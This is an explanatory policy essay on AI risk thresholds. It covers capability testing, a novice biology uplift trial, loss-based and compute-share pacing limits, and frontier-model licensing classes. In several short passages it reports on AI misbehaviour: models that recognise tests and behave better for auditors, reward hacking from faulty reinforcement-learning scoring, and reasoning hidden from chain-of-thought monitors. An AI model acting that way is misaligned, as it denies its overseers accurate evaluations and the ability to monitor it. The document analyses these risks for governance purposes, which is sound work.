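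None of the three frameworks gives a number for how much help is too much. Companies often ask instead whether they can rule out that a model has crossed the threshold. Anthropic applied its stronger safeguards to Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 because it could not rule this out, although it had not shown that the model was dangerous. OpenAI used the same reasoning in 2026, when it announced that it could not rule out critical cyber capabilities in a model. This is a good rule because a developer that can't measure a model's capabilities well has to apply the stronger safeguards. But the developer still decides how much evidence is enough to rule something out.

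The fifth step is also somewhat indefinite. OpenAI requires safeguards before the release of a model that reaches its "High" level, and also during development for one that reaches its "Critical" level. The commentary *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* objects that it is very unclear what level of assurance would suffice for the safeguards against misuse.

GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that Anthropic separates its own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry. For the novel-weapons threshold, it recommends that the industry adopt security at about the fourth of five levels on a scale from the think tank RAND, which would stop most attacks by leading state hackers. Anthropic itself promises protections at least as strong as its existing ones, extended to more uses. It justifies the difference by arguing that if a careful company paused alone, less careful ones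 would set the pace. That may be true, but crossing this threshold still does not commit the company to the safeguards it considers adequate.

### The trial with 153 novices

The best public evidence on how much AI helps a beginner comes from a randomised trial reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). In the summer of 2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience had eight weeks in a fully equipped laboratory. Of these, 77 chosen at random could use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with safety filters off. The other 76 had the internet with AI tools blocked. Nobody taught either group the techniques. The three core tasks were growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA and producing a virus of a kind used in gene therapy. Together, these tasks resemble the work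 of making a virus from its genetic sequence.

Four people with AI (5.2 percent) completed all three tasks, compared with five without it (6.6 percent). The groups did not differ significantly overall or on any individual task. Experts and experienced forecasters had predicted that 27 percent would complete all three with AI and 12 percent without.

So few people finished that the trial had only about a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling in the odds of success on the core sequence. When Hong and colleagues pooled the tasks afterwards, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a 95 percent range from 0.74 to 2.62. AI may therefore have slightly reduced a novice's chances or more than doubled them. The AI group was ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps tracked, and successfully grew cells about six days sooner.

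The models were good at explaining how to grow cells, but often recommended the wrong DNA sequences and materials. Both groups rated YouTube as their most helpful resource, probably because handling cells is easier to learn by watching somebody do it. That skill is practical knowledge in Scott's sense, which written benchmarks don't measure. Leading models had already outscored experts on written virology tests before the trial, but those scores were a poor guide to what a beginner could do with the models.

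The evidence since then is more worrying. In an October 2026 reply to a critic, quoted in Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (2026), Dario Amodei wrote that Anthropic had seen "concerning results in bio uplift trials" and had blocked possible attempts to misuse its models for bioweapons. Amodei was defending the company's record, but the filters are costly to Anthropic, which is some evidence that it takes the results seriously. The trial by Hong and colleagues also tested models that are now more than a year old, and they warn against treating it as an estimate of the worst case.

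Claude Opus 4 was one of the models available in the trial. The result neither shows nor rules out that it gave novices significant help. A regulator who required proof of danger would therefore not have restricted the model, while one who required proof of safety would have kept Anthropic's safeguards in place.

### Why a failed test proves little

A test result is a lower bound on what a model can do. A model that passes has the ability, but one that fails may lack it, or the testers may not have found the right way to ask. Researchers use the term elicitation for the work of getting a model's best performance, which includes writing better prompts, giving the model software tools and training it further on similar tasks.

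Even without better elicitation, a short run of failures leaves a lot of room. If a model succeeds with probability p on each independent attempt, the chance of seeing n failures in a row is (1 − p)^n. Setting that to 5 percent gives a rough upper limit:

highest plausible success rate ≈ 3 ÷ n

After 30 failures, the model could still have a success rate of almost 10 percent. At that rate, an attacker who made 50 attempts would have a better than 99 percent chance of at least one success, but would also need to recognise the right answer. A better prompt could raise the rate further, which the formula doesn't account for.

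Elicitation was uneven in the study by Hong and colleagues. Some participants barely used the models, while one used 1.4 million tokens, and 40 percent of the AI group never uploaded a picture. But heavier users were not significantly more successful at growing cells, so telling people to use the models more might not have changed the result. Models may also recognise that they are being tested and behave differently.

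Testers sometimes cannot find the upper limit of a model's abilities, even with their hardest tasks. When METR (2026) tested Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its most difficult software tasks in June, the model solved some that no public model in METR's earlier evaluations had solved. METR said it could not put an upper bound on the model's abilities with those tasks. It still judged that Mythos 5 was probably unable to automate research projects lasting several weeks, but it based that judgment partly on past trends and information from Anthropic.

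### What happens when a benchmark fills up

A low score on a capability benchmark is the most useful result for a developer that wants to show a model is safe. As models approach full marks, the benchmark no longer provides that reassurance or distinguishes a strong model from a stronger one.

Scores on capability tests can rise quickly. The newsletter Understanding AI reports that the best model scored 13.4 percent on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions in many subjects, when the exam came out. Google's Gemini 3.1 later scored 44.7 percent. The Next Web reports that Anthropic's clearest evaluations of AI's ability to do research already no longer register gains.

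METR tried to avoid this by measuring tasks by how long they take people. It times skilled people on each task, then finds the task length at which a model succeeds in half its attempts. The scale has no maximum score, but METR still needs tasks long enough to challenge the model. In March, METR (2026) warned that results were becoming more sensitive to analysis choices as models solved most of the tasks. Correcting one statistical mistake lowered its estimates for recent models by up to 20 percent and changed those for older models less.

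The full title of METR's next update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), also describes these capabilities as "getting harder to measure". METR included much longer tasks and some that call for judgement, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models did worse on the judgement tasks than on coding. In one judgement task, METR asked models to design new evaluations, and its staff considered none of them useful.

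That last result is reassuring about how far models can take over research, but it is bad news for testing. If models could write good tests, evaluators could replace old tests as fast as models solved them. For now, people have to write the tests, and the tasks are getting more expensive. Paying three experts $100 an hour to complete a 40-hour task costs $12,000, and that tells METR how long people take on only one task.

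### Developers as their own examiners

Anthropic's staff write its thresholds, choose the tests and draft the risk reports. Its chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, decide whether the assessment is adequate. The company's August report includes a section in which Claude reviews the risk assessment. At OpenAI, an internal group of company leaders recommends the safeguards. A review of the newest Google DeepMind policy, *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, describes it as an improvement that still depends on internal judgement with limited outside accountability.

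Developers know their models best, so any examiner would need their help. But a company loses money if it finds its own model too dangerous to release, and it can avoid that finding without lying, by choosing a weaker test or stopping elicitation early.

Anthropic's policy requires an outside review when a report is heavily redacted and covers a model that has crossed the threshold for automated AI research. Anthropic itself decides whether a model has crossed that threshold. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, which oversees the company, can also demand a review, but it had not done so when The Next Web described the August report.

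Outsiders have reviewed the reports anyway. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, assessed for METR whether Anthropic's models might cause a catastrophe by acting against the company's intentions. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk low, but they based this mainly on the models' limited abilities, and they called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Their review covered misalignment rather than biological weapons, but it matters for any capability threshold because an argument based on limited ability gets weaker with each new model.

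METR reached a similarly mixed conclusion about automated research. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but finds it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. METR's earlier review of the February report, *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, had concluded that Anthropic did not adequately support its case.

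The policy's threshold for AI research is closer to a number than its threshold for weapons. A model can cross the research threshold in several ways, one of which is AI progress doubling in speed, plausibly because of automation. If effective compute normally grew 9-fold in a year, doubling the rate would mean 81-fold growth, because a year would bring two years' progress. Anthropic says its own research is significantly faster but not yet twice as fast. Even with a number, judging whether a model has crossed the threshold requires someone to estimate how fast progress would have been without AI.

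Readers can check little of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it could help competitors. For an evaluation of Claude Mythos 5.1, METR (2026) relied mainly on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, and the company could review and edit the summary. Anthropic could also have vetoed the October review, but it made no redactions and METR did not change its conclusions. So METR can publish criticism under these arrangements, but only if the company allows it.

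*Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) argues that it is too early to talk of auditing because there are no settled methods for measuring whether AI systems might try to escape human control. Methods for testing biological capabilities are better established. Hong and colleagues registered their main outcome before the trial, used assessors who did not know which participants had AI, and published enough detail for others to criticise the result. A regulator could require the same of a developer's own trials.

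### Whether imperfect tests are still better than compute

Despite these problems, defenders of capability thresholds can argue that tests track danger more closely than a count of operations does. Hong and colleagues' trial left uncertainty about how much the models helped, but no one could have learned from the models' training compute that they explained cell culture well and chose DNA fragments badly. Tests also detect gains from post-training and from training on a larger model's output, which a compute total may leave out.

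This is convincing for the decision to release a model but less so for earlier decisions, because the most informative evidence arrives last. A developer knows its planned compute before training starts and can follow pretraining loss during the run. It can also run benchmarks on unfinished versions, but post-training may change the scores. Most dangerous-capability tests need a nearly finished model, and there may be little time for them. METR had access to Mythos 5.1 for ten business days. The novice trial ended in August 2025, and Hong and colleagues published it in February 2026, after several newer models had come out.

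A capability threshold therefore cannot stop a developer from training a dangerous model unless tests of earlier versions give enough warning. It may also come too late to prevent theft or misuse inside the company, since staff can use a model before its release. Anthropic's original 2023 policy dealt with this by using compute to decide when to test capabilities. It required new tests whenever effective compute grew fourfold, including during training, and the results determined what the company had to do.

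Version 3.4 has a looser schedule, under which Anthropic publishes a risk report every three to six months and adds analysis when it releases a significantly more capable model. If the length of tasks that models can complete doubles every four months, it grows 1.7-fold in three months and 2.8-fold in six. If Anthropic decides that a model used only inside the company poses significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research than those it has already analysed, it has 30 days to publish an analysis. This deadline does not apply to risks from biological weapons.

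## Limiting pretraining loss or research compute

Testing a finished model comes too late to stop a developer from training it, and counting operations misses models trained with unusually efficient methods. In the autumn of 2026, AI companies and their critics argued publicly about what to measure instead. The question had become more urgent because some of the companies now said they wanted to slow down.

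Amodei argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026) that developers must improve their models' capabilities more slowly so that work on preventing harm can keep up. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, reports that Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of SpaceX responded favourably. Karpf objects to letting Amodei set the pace, and points out that Anthropic was winning the race it proposed to slow. Rival companies have similar grounds for suspicion, so any agreement between them needs a measure that each can check and that doesn't favour whoever proposed it.

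### OpenAI's proposed limit

On 22 November Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed pretraining loss as the basis for such a measure and published the losses of 13 OpenAI models. Under his proposal, developers would agree on "common limits", based on loss and other measurements, and promise not to cross each one until they could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough to meet a set milestone. His example of a milestone was a successor to chain-of-thought monitors, which read the reasoning a model writes out before it answers. A week later, Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that Altman and OpenAI's Greg Brockman also wanted agreed limits, with safeguards required before each step up.

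To measure loss, a developer shows the model a text it has not seen and records the probability it gives to each token that actually comes next:

loss = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N) ÷ N

N is the number of tokens in the text, and p₁ is the probability the model gave to the first token in the text. A model that always gave the correct token a probability of one half would have a loss of 0.69, which corresponds to a perplexity of 2.

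Pachocki expects "further transformative capabilities" at a loss of about 0.68 to 0.70 but does not know what they will be. OpenAI's best released model, GPT-6.2 Astra, has a loss of 0.761, and an unreleased model from November has a loss of 0.732. At the pace METR measured for 2026, OpenAI would reach 0.70 about two and a half months after the November model, although that pace may not last.

A loss limit is easier to keep up to date than a compute cap. Better data and network designs lower the loss just as extra chips do, so nobody has to estimate the yearly gain in algorithmic efficiency. A developer can also follow the loss during a run and stop before reinforcement learning begins.

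The weakness of a limit on loss is that the number is hard to choose. Mowshowitz quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of MIRI, as saying that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which loss. The window of 0.68 to 0.70 lies just beyond OpenAI's best model, much as the first compute thresholds lay close to the largest models of their time.

### Losses from different tokenisers

A tokeniser is the software that splits text into tokens, and each company writes its own. For example, GPT-3 used about 50,000 distinct tokens and GPT-4 used about 100,000, according to *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models*. The choice of tokeniser affects the loss because the loss formula divides by the number of tokens.

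Suppose two models predict the word "unbelievable" equally well, but one tokeniser splits it into two pieces and the other into four.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens in the word | 2 | 4 |
| Probability given to each correct token | 1/4 | 1/2 |
| Probability given to the whole word | 1/16 | 1/16 |
| Loss per token | 1.39 | 0.69 |
| Loss per byte | 0.23 | 0.23 |

A loss limit of 1.0 per token would forbid Model B and allow Model A. Dividing the loss by bytes instead of tokens removes the difference, because both companies store the word as the same 12 bytes, one for each letter.

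*OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Manheim, 2026) raised this problem on the day OpenAI published its proposal. Anthropic uses many more tokens per word than OpenAI, so a limit on loss per token would make Anthropic's models look closer to the limit than they are. OpenAI staff quickly replied that they had not made a specific proposal and that adjusting for this difference was easy. The adjustment is mathematically easy, but Manheim thinks anyone proposing a common rule in good faith should not leave competitors to explain why it is unfair to them. A per-token limit would depend on a unit that each company controls, as French rents depended on the size of the lord's bushel.

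OpenAI's series may have the same flaw. Mowshowitz reports a concern that the company did not correct for changing tokenisers between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. If the new tokeniser produced fewer, longer tokens, each one would be harder to predict, and the chart would understate the progress between those models.

Per-byte figures still depend on the test text. Anthropic published its own losses on 4 December, including 0.237 for Claude Fable 5.2, but that figure should not be compared with OpenAI's 0.761. In *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, Faisal (2026) relays Kaplan's warning that each company used its own data and units, so only the shapes of the curves are comparable. A third party could test every company's models on the same secret text. Secrecy would matter because a developer near the limit would want to keep its loss high by avoiding training on similar text, whereas the usual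 concern is that developers will train on the test.

### What loss leaves out

In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) list four difficulties that Pachocki acknowledged. Companies' losses are hard to compare. Loss is not tied to the tests developers use to decide how to respond to a danger. It doesn't reflect advances outside pretraining. Nobody knows its floor, the lowest loss any model could reach given that text is never fully predictable. Going from 0.73 to 0.70 on OpenAI's code would remove almost a quarter of the avoidable error if the floor were 0.60, but 7 percent if it were 0.30.

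Kaplan's reply of 4 December focuses on the advances outside pretraining. The Chinese technology outlet 机器之心 reports the reply's figures in *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). They include scores on Anthropic's internal version of Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index*, which combines many benchmarks into one scale.

| Model | Pretraining loss | Index score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
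| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4o and o3 have almost the same loss, but o3 scores 22 points higher. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, attributes much of that gain to reinforcement learning. A loss limit of 0.89 would have stopped OpenAI from training GPT-4.5 while allowing the stronger o3. Kaplan concludes that a model's loss indicates its likely minimum capability, but not its maximum. A cap is meant to keep permitted models from being too capable, so it has to limit the maximum.

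Results from Anthropic's 2026 models suggest that these OpenAI models are not a special case, even though they come from the period when developers first got large gains from reinforcement learning. Between Fable 5 and Fable 5.1, loss fell by only 0.002 and the index rose by 4.7 points. Between Fable 5.1 and Fable 5.2, loss fell by 0.011 and the index rose by 4.8 points.

A loss limit could still slow progress considerably, by up to half if Ivanov's findings on open models also hold for developers who put all their effort into post-training.

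### Raising the loss on purpose

Kaplan also argues that developers could easily distort the measure. They normally change the parameters less towards the end of pretraining, which lowers the loss, and they could alter that schedule. They could also add a second training goal alongside predicting text, or let the format of the test drift from that of their training data. Any of these could raise the loss without weakening the model after reinforcement learning.

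The effect could be large. For example, a developer could add a token that never occurs in real text and train the model to always give it half the probability. Every correct token would then get half its former probability, which would raise the loss by ln 2, or about 0.69. That would nearly double GPT-6.2 Astra's loss, and the developer could delete the extra token afterwards.

Larsen and colleagues give a more extreme example, a capable model that never uses the letter Z. It assigns zero probability to any token containing one, so its loss is infinite. Auditors who read the training code and data would catch tricks like these. They could also train the model a little further to bring out abilities the company had hidden. But a company might have good reasons to switch to a different training objective, such as predicting several tokens at once, which would make it unclear whether the company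 had gamed the limit.

Manheim thinks loss is harder to manipulate than most plausible measures. In a comment on the same post, Zach Stein-Perlman expects that a developer could easily raise loss while barely harming the abilities the developer cares about. Kaplan's commercial argument supports Stein-Perlman's view. Customers do not buy a model for its loss, so a developer gives up almost nothing by making it worse, whereas a developer that wants a lower index score has to weaken its product or lie about it. Companies would have a strong reason to cheat under a binding limit, though they have little reason to do so with a voluntary chart.

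### Which stage of training is riskier

Finally, Kaplan objects that limiting only pretraining would push developers towards smaller base models with much heavier reinforcement learning. Anthropic runs thousands of reinforcement learning environments, which are sets of tasks with automatic scoring. A mistake in the scoring can teach a model to pursue points instead of doing what its developers want, and more intense training amplifies this effect.

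As evidence, Anthropic released misalignment scores (lower is better) from automated audits of four models post-trained at about the same time. The smallest model, Haiku 5.5, scored 3.19, Sonnet 5.5 scored 3.10, Opus 5.5 scored 2.79 and Fable 5.2 scored 2.67, so behaviour improved as the base models got stronger. But four models are very few, and Fable 5.2 also showed the most awareness of being tested, so it may have behaved better only for the auditors. Kaplan calls the evidence preliminary.

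OpenAI worries about the opposite danger. A stronger base model can do more of its reasoning without writing it down, so a monitor can't read that reasoning. OpenAI has found that the range of tasks its models can do without written reasoning grows as loss falls, and it reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning had become somewhat less readable. Kaplan accepts this but expects stronger base models to make better monitors too.

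Neither company has shown which effect is larger. A loss limit tied to better monitoring directly addresses the main danger if that danger is hidden reasoning, but it could make models less safe if the main danger is faulty reinforcement learning.

### A capability index as the limit

Kaplan would keep loss as an early warning and combine it with three other measures: a capability index calculated after post-training, tests of whether a model can evade its monitors, and an estimate of how much AI is speeding up AI research. Outside evaluators embedded in the companies would check the results on unreleased models. Anthropic and OpenAI have both committed to admitting such evaluators.

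A capability index would have ranked o3 above GPT-4.5, whereas pretraining loss did not. But as with any capability test, a developer learns the score only after building the model. Anthropic's strongest internal model scored 186.3 in November, 6.9 points above Fable 5.2. A limit of 180 could have restricted what Anthropic did with that model, but could have stopped its training only if somebody had forecast the score.

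Scores also depend on test settings. Anthropic tested Claude with its best internal settings and OpenAI's models with public ones, so the comparison probably favors Claude. A binding index would need common settings, a fixed list of benchmarks and a procedure for replacing those that models had mastered. Companies would have reason to argue over each replacement, because a new benchmark could raise or lower their models' scores relative to the limit.

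### Capping the compute spent on research

In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Dean and Larsen (2026) propose to limit the share of a company's compute that goes into making models more capable, rather than restrict the models themselves. In their example, a company reduces that share from 66 percent to 20 percent and uses 51 percent to serve customers. Kaplan's view gives the approach some support. Kaplan thinks compute may still be the most important resource in AI research because experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning use so much of it, even though single Claude runs need less than outsiders had assumed.

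The company first keeps a log of every job its chips run. Each entry lists the chip type, the number of chip-hours and who started the job. Research entries also include the code and datasets, with links to any AI agents that started the job or were started by it. Entries for customer use record which model ran and whether the company later trained on the output. They also include the conversation, unless the customer's contract forbids keeping it.

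Staff and AI classifiers then convert the chip-hours to a common unit, such as H100-equivalents, and sort the jobs. Any job that helps capabilities counts as capabilities work, even if it also helps safety. In the example without pacing, capabilities research takes 64 percent and customer use that feeds back into training takes another 2 percent, which gives the total of 66 percent.

Every two weeks or so, the company publishes its compute shares, methods, estimated error and any discrepancies the auditor could not resolve. It also describes perhaps 30 projects from outside the capabilities category, chosen at random in proportion to their compute. If a tenth of the compute outside that category really went to capabilities work, a sample of 30 would have a 96 percent chance of including at least one such project. At 2 percent, the chance would be only 45 percent. Readers would also have to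 recognise the project as capabilities work from the company's own description.

An outside auditor checks the disclosure. Dean and Larsen want companies to publish it where false statements have consequences, first in the safety framework that California requires and later in financial reports. Anthropic already does part of this. Its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, from September, includes a snapshot of how the company divides its compute.

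Dean and Larsen admit that the basic version is not robust enough to verify a slowdown. Executives could lie, or employees could hide work from them. Even without intending to deceive, a company could rely on computation outside its own log or put capabilities work in the wrong category. They estimate that extra auditing could limit the error to about 6 percent even against a company trying to cheat, though nobody has tried the system under pressure. If that means 6 percent of all compute, a company reporting 20 percent might be using 26 percent, still far below 66.

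Defining capabilities work will probably cause the most trouble. In *How should we define "capabilities activities" for the purpose of pacing?*, Westover and Sheffield (2026) note that the simplest rule would count everything an AI company does. They exempt some safety work and product development, but would rather count harmless work by mistake than miss work that speeds up AI progress. This preference makes sense for a limit companies will try to evade, though it discourages safety research that might also improve a model.

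A limit on the share of compute spent on research also loosens as the company grows. Cutting the share from 66 to 20 percent reduces research compute by a factor of 3.3, but a company that doubled its total compute every year would return to its old level of research compute after about 21 months. The permitted share would have to keep falling to prevent this.

### What each limit stores up

Almost any slowdown creates an overhang, which is progress that a company holds back and can release quickly later. Larsen and colleagues compare the overhangs from a loss limit, a cap on research compute and a deployment lag. A deployment lag is a waiting period before a company may use a new model, for example in its own research. Amodei has proposed such a period. According to 机器之心, he also announced that Anthropic would delay pretraining its next frontier model by at least six weeks.

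| Limit | What continues | What builds up | How it could come back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining loss | Research on training methods, and post-training | Unused algorithms | A company trains a much stronger model in one step |
| Share of compute for research | Serving customers and safety work | Compute available for research | A company moves its chips back to research |
| Deployment lag | Training new models | Undeployed models | A company puts finished models to work |

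The jump when a loss limit ends could be large. If OpenAI's loss would otherwise have kept falling at its 2026 pace, a year-long limit would delay a fall of about 0.16, roughly the difference in loss between GPT-4 and GPT-6.2 Astra. Safety researchers would have no intermediate models to study before the new one arrived.

Unused algorithms are also easy to steal, and a thief outside the agreement could use them immediately. Largely for this reason, Stein-Perlman prefers caps on research compute and ranks deployment lags second. Spare compute seems the safest thing to store, because a company that moves its chips back to research still has to make the discoveries, and until it does there are no results to steal.

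Larsen helped write the compute proposal but also supports a loss limit. Writing for the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, Larsen and colleagues consider it worse than the alternatives but better than nothing. They argue that an overhang does net harm only if the later burst does more harm than the delay did good, and that companies might lift the limit gradually or never. They expect auditors to notice blatant gaming and improve the standard. The limit omits post-training, but they think an incomplete limit could lead to a fuller one, and that this benefit probably outweighs the risk of crowding out better rules.

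They support Pachocki's proposal only if a reasonable third party judges compliance, and the proposal does not name one. They would be much more enthusiastic if it also restricted research on pretraining algorithms. They also think it plausible that today's base models are already good enough for post-training alone to produce an AI researcher better than any human. Such a system could most likely help build still stronger ones despite the limit, so the rules for post-training would be needed soon.

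## Sorting developers and models into licensing categories

A voluntary limit on loss or research compute binds the companies that sign up to it, but a law has to state whom it covers, so its drafters turn measurements into legal classes. Training compute is a quantity, but a company's duties under California's SB 53 depend on whether it is a "large frontier developer".

To turn a quantity into a category, drafters have to decide where to set the cut-off, whether to add other conditions, and when a developer or model can leave the category. In California, a company remains a frontier developer on the basis of one past frontier model, but it is a *large* frontier developer only if it and its affiliates had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year, so it can leave that category if their revenue falls to that level or below.

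Drafters also choose a name for the category. LawAI's *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* compares "dual-use foundation models" in President Biden's order, "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk" in the EU's AI Act, and "frontier models," the term researchers and some legislators use. The names refer to roughly the same systems, but a model can belong to one class and not another.

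Once a class exists, people start to fit it. Scott gives the example of an 1849 decree in which the Spanish governor of the Philippines ordered people to take permanent surnames from a printed catalogue. The names were arbitrary at first, but they became people's real names after tax collectors and schools began to use them. The class "large frontier developer" could change companies in a similar way. Companies in the class must write a safety framework, so they hire people to maintain it, and customers may come to expect one. A company just outside the class has much less reason to write one.

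### Registration, disclosure and permission

A registration rule requires a developer to tell the government that it exists and what it is doing. A disclosure rule also requires it to publish or submit information about its models and safety practices. A licensing rule bars it from training or releasing a model until an official approves. If the government does nothing, a registered developer can go ahead, but a licence applicant has to wait.

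Registration and disclosure requirements already exist. Developers must notify the European Commission about models above its threshold, and New York's amended RAISE Act requires large developers to file a statement naming their owners. California, New York and Illinois all require developers to publish safety information. AEI calls mandatory transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can. The White House and several leading companies signed a joint commitment in October 2026, but *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* (Londono, 2026) notes that it is voluntary.

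No American or European law requires a licence to train or release a frontier model. China comes closest, since its 2023 rules on generative AI require a security assessment and a government filing before many public services can launch. Those checks mostly concern content the government dislikes, such as political criticism. In the United States, the Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group, published a model bill in 2024 that would have sorted systems into tiers of concern and required permits for the most worrying ones. Mowshowitz examined the bill clause by clause in *RTFB*. Congress never took it up.

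The main federal bill now before Congress, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), would require large developers to register. They could not "develop, deploy, or operate a frontier model" without a current disclosure statement and payment of a fee, with a penalty of $10,000 a day. This requirement resembles a licence, but the statement contains only names, addresses, owners and contacts, and the bill gives officials no power to reject a complete one. The bill would create actual licences only for the organisations that evaluate developers.

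Developers may already face an informal version of licensing. *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* (2026), by Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group that wants stronger rules, says the administration is preventing model releases on criteria it has not specified. If so, American companies bear the main burden of a licence without a published standard they could meet or a clear decision they could appeal.

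### The classes compared

The table includes the framework that Anthropic published in June 2026 and later turned into its draft bill. Huxiu's *Anthropic被曝向美国国会议员递交前沿AI安全法案草案，拟将叫停前沿模型权力纳入联邦法院程序* (2026) gives the framework's conditions.

| Law or proposal | Basic class | Stricter class | Main additions for the stricter class | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | General-purpose model, in practice above about 10^23 operations | Systemic-risk model: presumed above 10^25, or designated | Notification, testing, risk reduction, security, incident reports | In force |
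| California SB 53 | Developer of a model above 10^26 | Revenue above $500 million | Safety framework, summaries of risk from internal use | In force |
| New York RAISE Act | As in California | As in California | Similar, plus a filing with a new state office | Signed December 2025, amended March 2026 |
| Illinois SB 315 | As in California | As in California | Similar, plus an independent audit | Signed July 2026 |
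| FRONTIER Act, large | Developer of a model above 10^26 | Over three years, revenue above $50 million **and** at least $1 billion spent on AI development | Safety framework, yearly audit, registration, reports on internal use | In committee as of September 2026 |
| FRONTIER Act, very large | The same | Over three years, revenue above $5 billion **and** at least $10 billion spent | Continuing assessment by a licensed evaluator | The same |
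| Anthropic's framework | Model above 10^25, and either AI revenue above $500 million or more than $1 billion a year spent on research | None | None | Basis of a draft bill, not introduced |

The state laws are this similar because New York revised its definition. According to the Center for Data Innovation's *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too* (2026), the original RAISE Act had a $100 million cost condition and covered distilled models, and legislators removed both to match California. The change makes compliance simpler for developers, but it removed the part of the definition best suited to covering distilled models, which can be highly capable for the compute they use. Dunne (2026) describes the three state laws as an apparently coordinated set, with Illinois adding the audit.

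The AI Act treats some open models more leniently. A developer that releases a general-purpose model's parameters under a free and open licence does not have to write the technical documentation that the Act otherwise requires for regulators and for companies building on the model. It must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data. The exemption does not cover models with systemic risk or licences that forbid commercial use. The reasoning is that an open release already gives outsiders much of what the documentation would. That is sensible for weak models, but releasing a dangerous model openly calls for more care because the developer cannot recall the parameters once people have downloaded them. The FRONTIER Act reflects this concern by listing the release of a model's parameters among the changes that can require a new risk assessment.

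Under the European Commission's guidelines, a company that modifies somebody else's model also becomes a regulated developer if the modification takes more than a third of the original model's training compute. The company's duties then cover only what it changed.

### Three invented companies

Suppose a retailer with $20 billion in revenue spends $2 billion a year on AI, and its largest model took 8 × 10^24 operations to train. In Europe it is an ordinary provider of a general-purpose model, unless the Commission designates the model as a systemic risk. It has no duties under the frontier laws in California, New York and Illinois, and would have none under the FRONTIER Act, because its finances matter only once it crosses the compute threshold. Anthropic's disclosure about its own training runs suggests that the retailer could have excellent researchers and a very capable model and still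 be in none of these American classes. A Michigan bill would cover it, since that bill ignores compute and applies to anyone who spent $100 million in the past year and $5 million on a single model, as the Reason Foundation's *California's AI law works by staying narrow* explains. The retailer's largest training run cost about $11 million at the rental price used earlier.

Suppose a start-up with 40 employees downloads an open model trained with 3 × 10^25 operations and fine-tunes it with another 2 × 10^23. Under the European rules, a company that modifies a model becomes responsible as a provider when it uses a third of the original training compute, which here is 10^25 operations. The start-up has used 2 percent of that, and reaching the threshold would cost it about $14 million in computing. The original developer keeps its duties and can't use the open-source exemption, because its model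 is above the systemic-risk threshold. In the United States, neither company is covered.

If the open model had instead taken 2 × 10^26 operations to train, the start-up would still appear to be outside SB 53. The FRONTIER Act is less clear, because it defines a frontier developer as an entity that has trained a frontier model "using a quantity of computing power" above the threshold, and that quantity includes the original training run. A court could read this as covering the start-up, which would then have to produce a transparency report before each release and report any serious incident within 72 hours. The sponsors probably did not intend this, and a few more words in the definition would make its scope clear.

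The hardest case to classify is a laboratory that uses its best model only internally. Suppose it has spent $1.5 billion a year for three years, has no sales, and uses a model trained with 3 × 10^26 operations only for its own research. The AI Act mainly covers models placed on the European market, and one of its recitals excludes purely internal use that is not essential to a product and does not affect people's rights. The laboratory is therefore probably outside the Act until it releases something. In California it is a frontier developer but not a large one, so it needs no safety framework, and it owes no transparency report until it releases a model. Its only significant remaining duty there is to report critical safety incidents.

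The blog post *Congress moves at tech pace* calls this problem the "Ilya loophole", apparently after Ilya Sutskever, who founded a laboratory that planned to sell nothing before it had built superintelligence. An earlier federal draft based duties on revenue alone, so such a laboratory could have trained frontier models without any duties. The post praises the FRONTIER Act for fixing this, since its lowest tier has no revenue condition, but the fix is partial. The laboratory in the example has spent $4.5 billion, well over the $1 billion needed for the large tier, yet it stays in the lowest tier because it has not earned $50 million. It would therefore need no framework or audit and would not have to report on internal use, although it uses the model only internally.

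If the same laboratory began selling an older model for $100 million a year, the FRONTIER Act would require it to send officials a quarterly summary of the catastrophic risks from its internal models, even though the secret model had not changed. Replacing the "and" between revenue and spending with "or" would close this gap. Anthropic's framework already uses "or", so it would cover the laboratory because of its research spending.

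### The case for requiring permission

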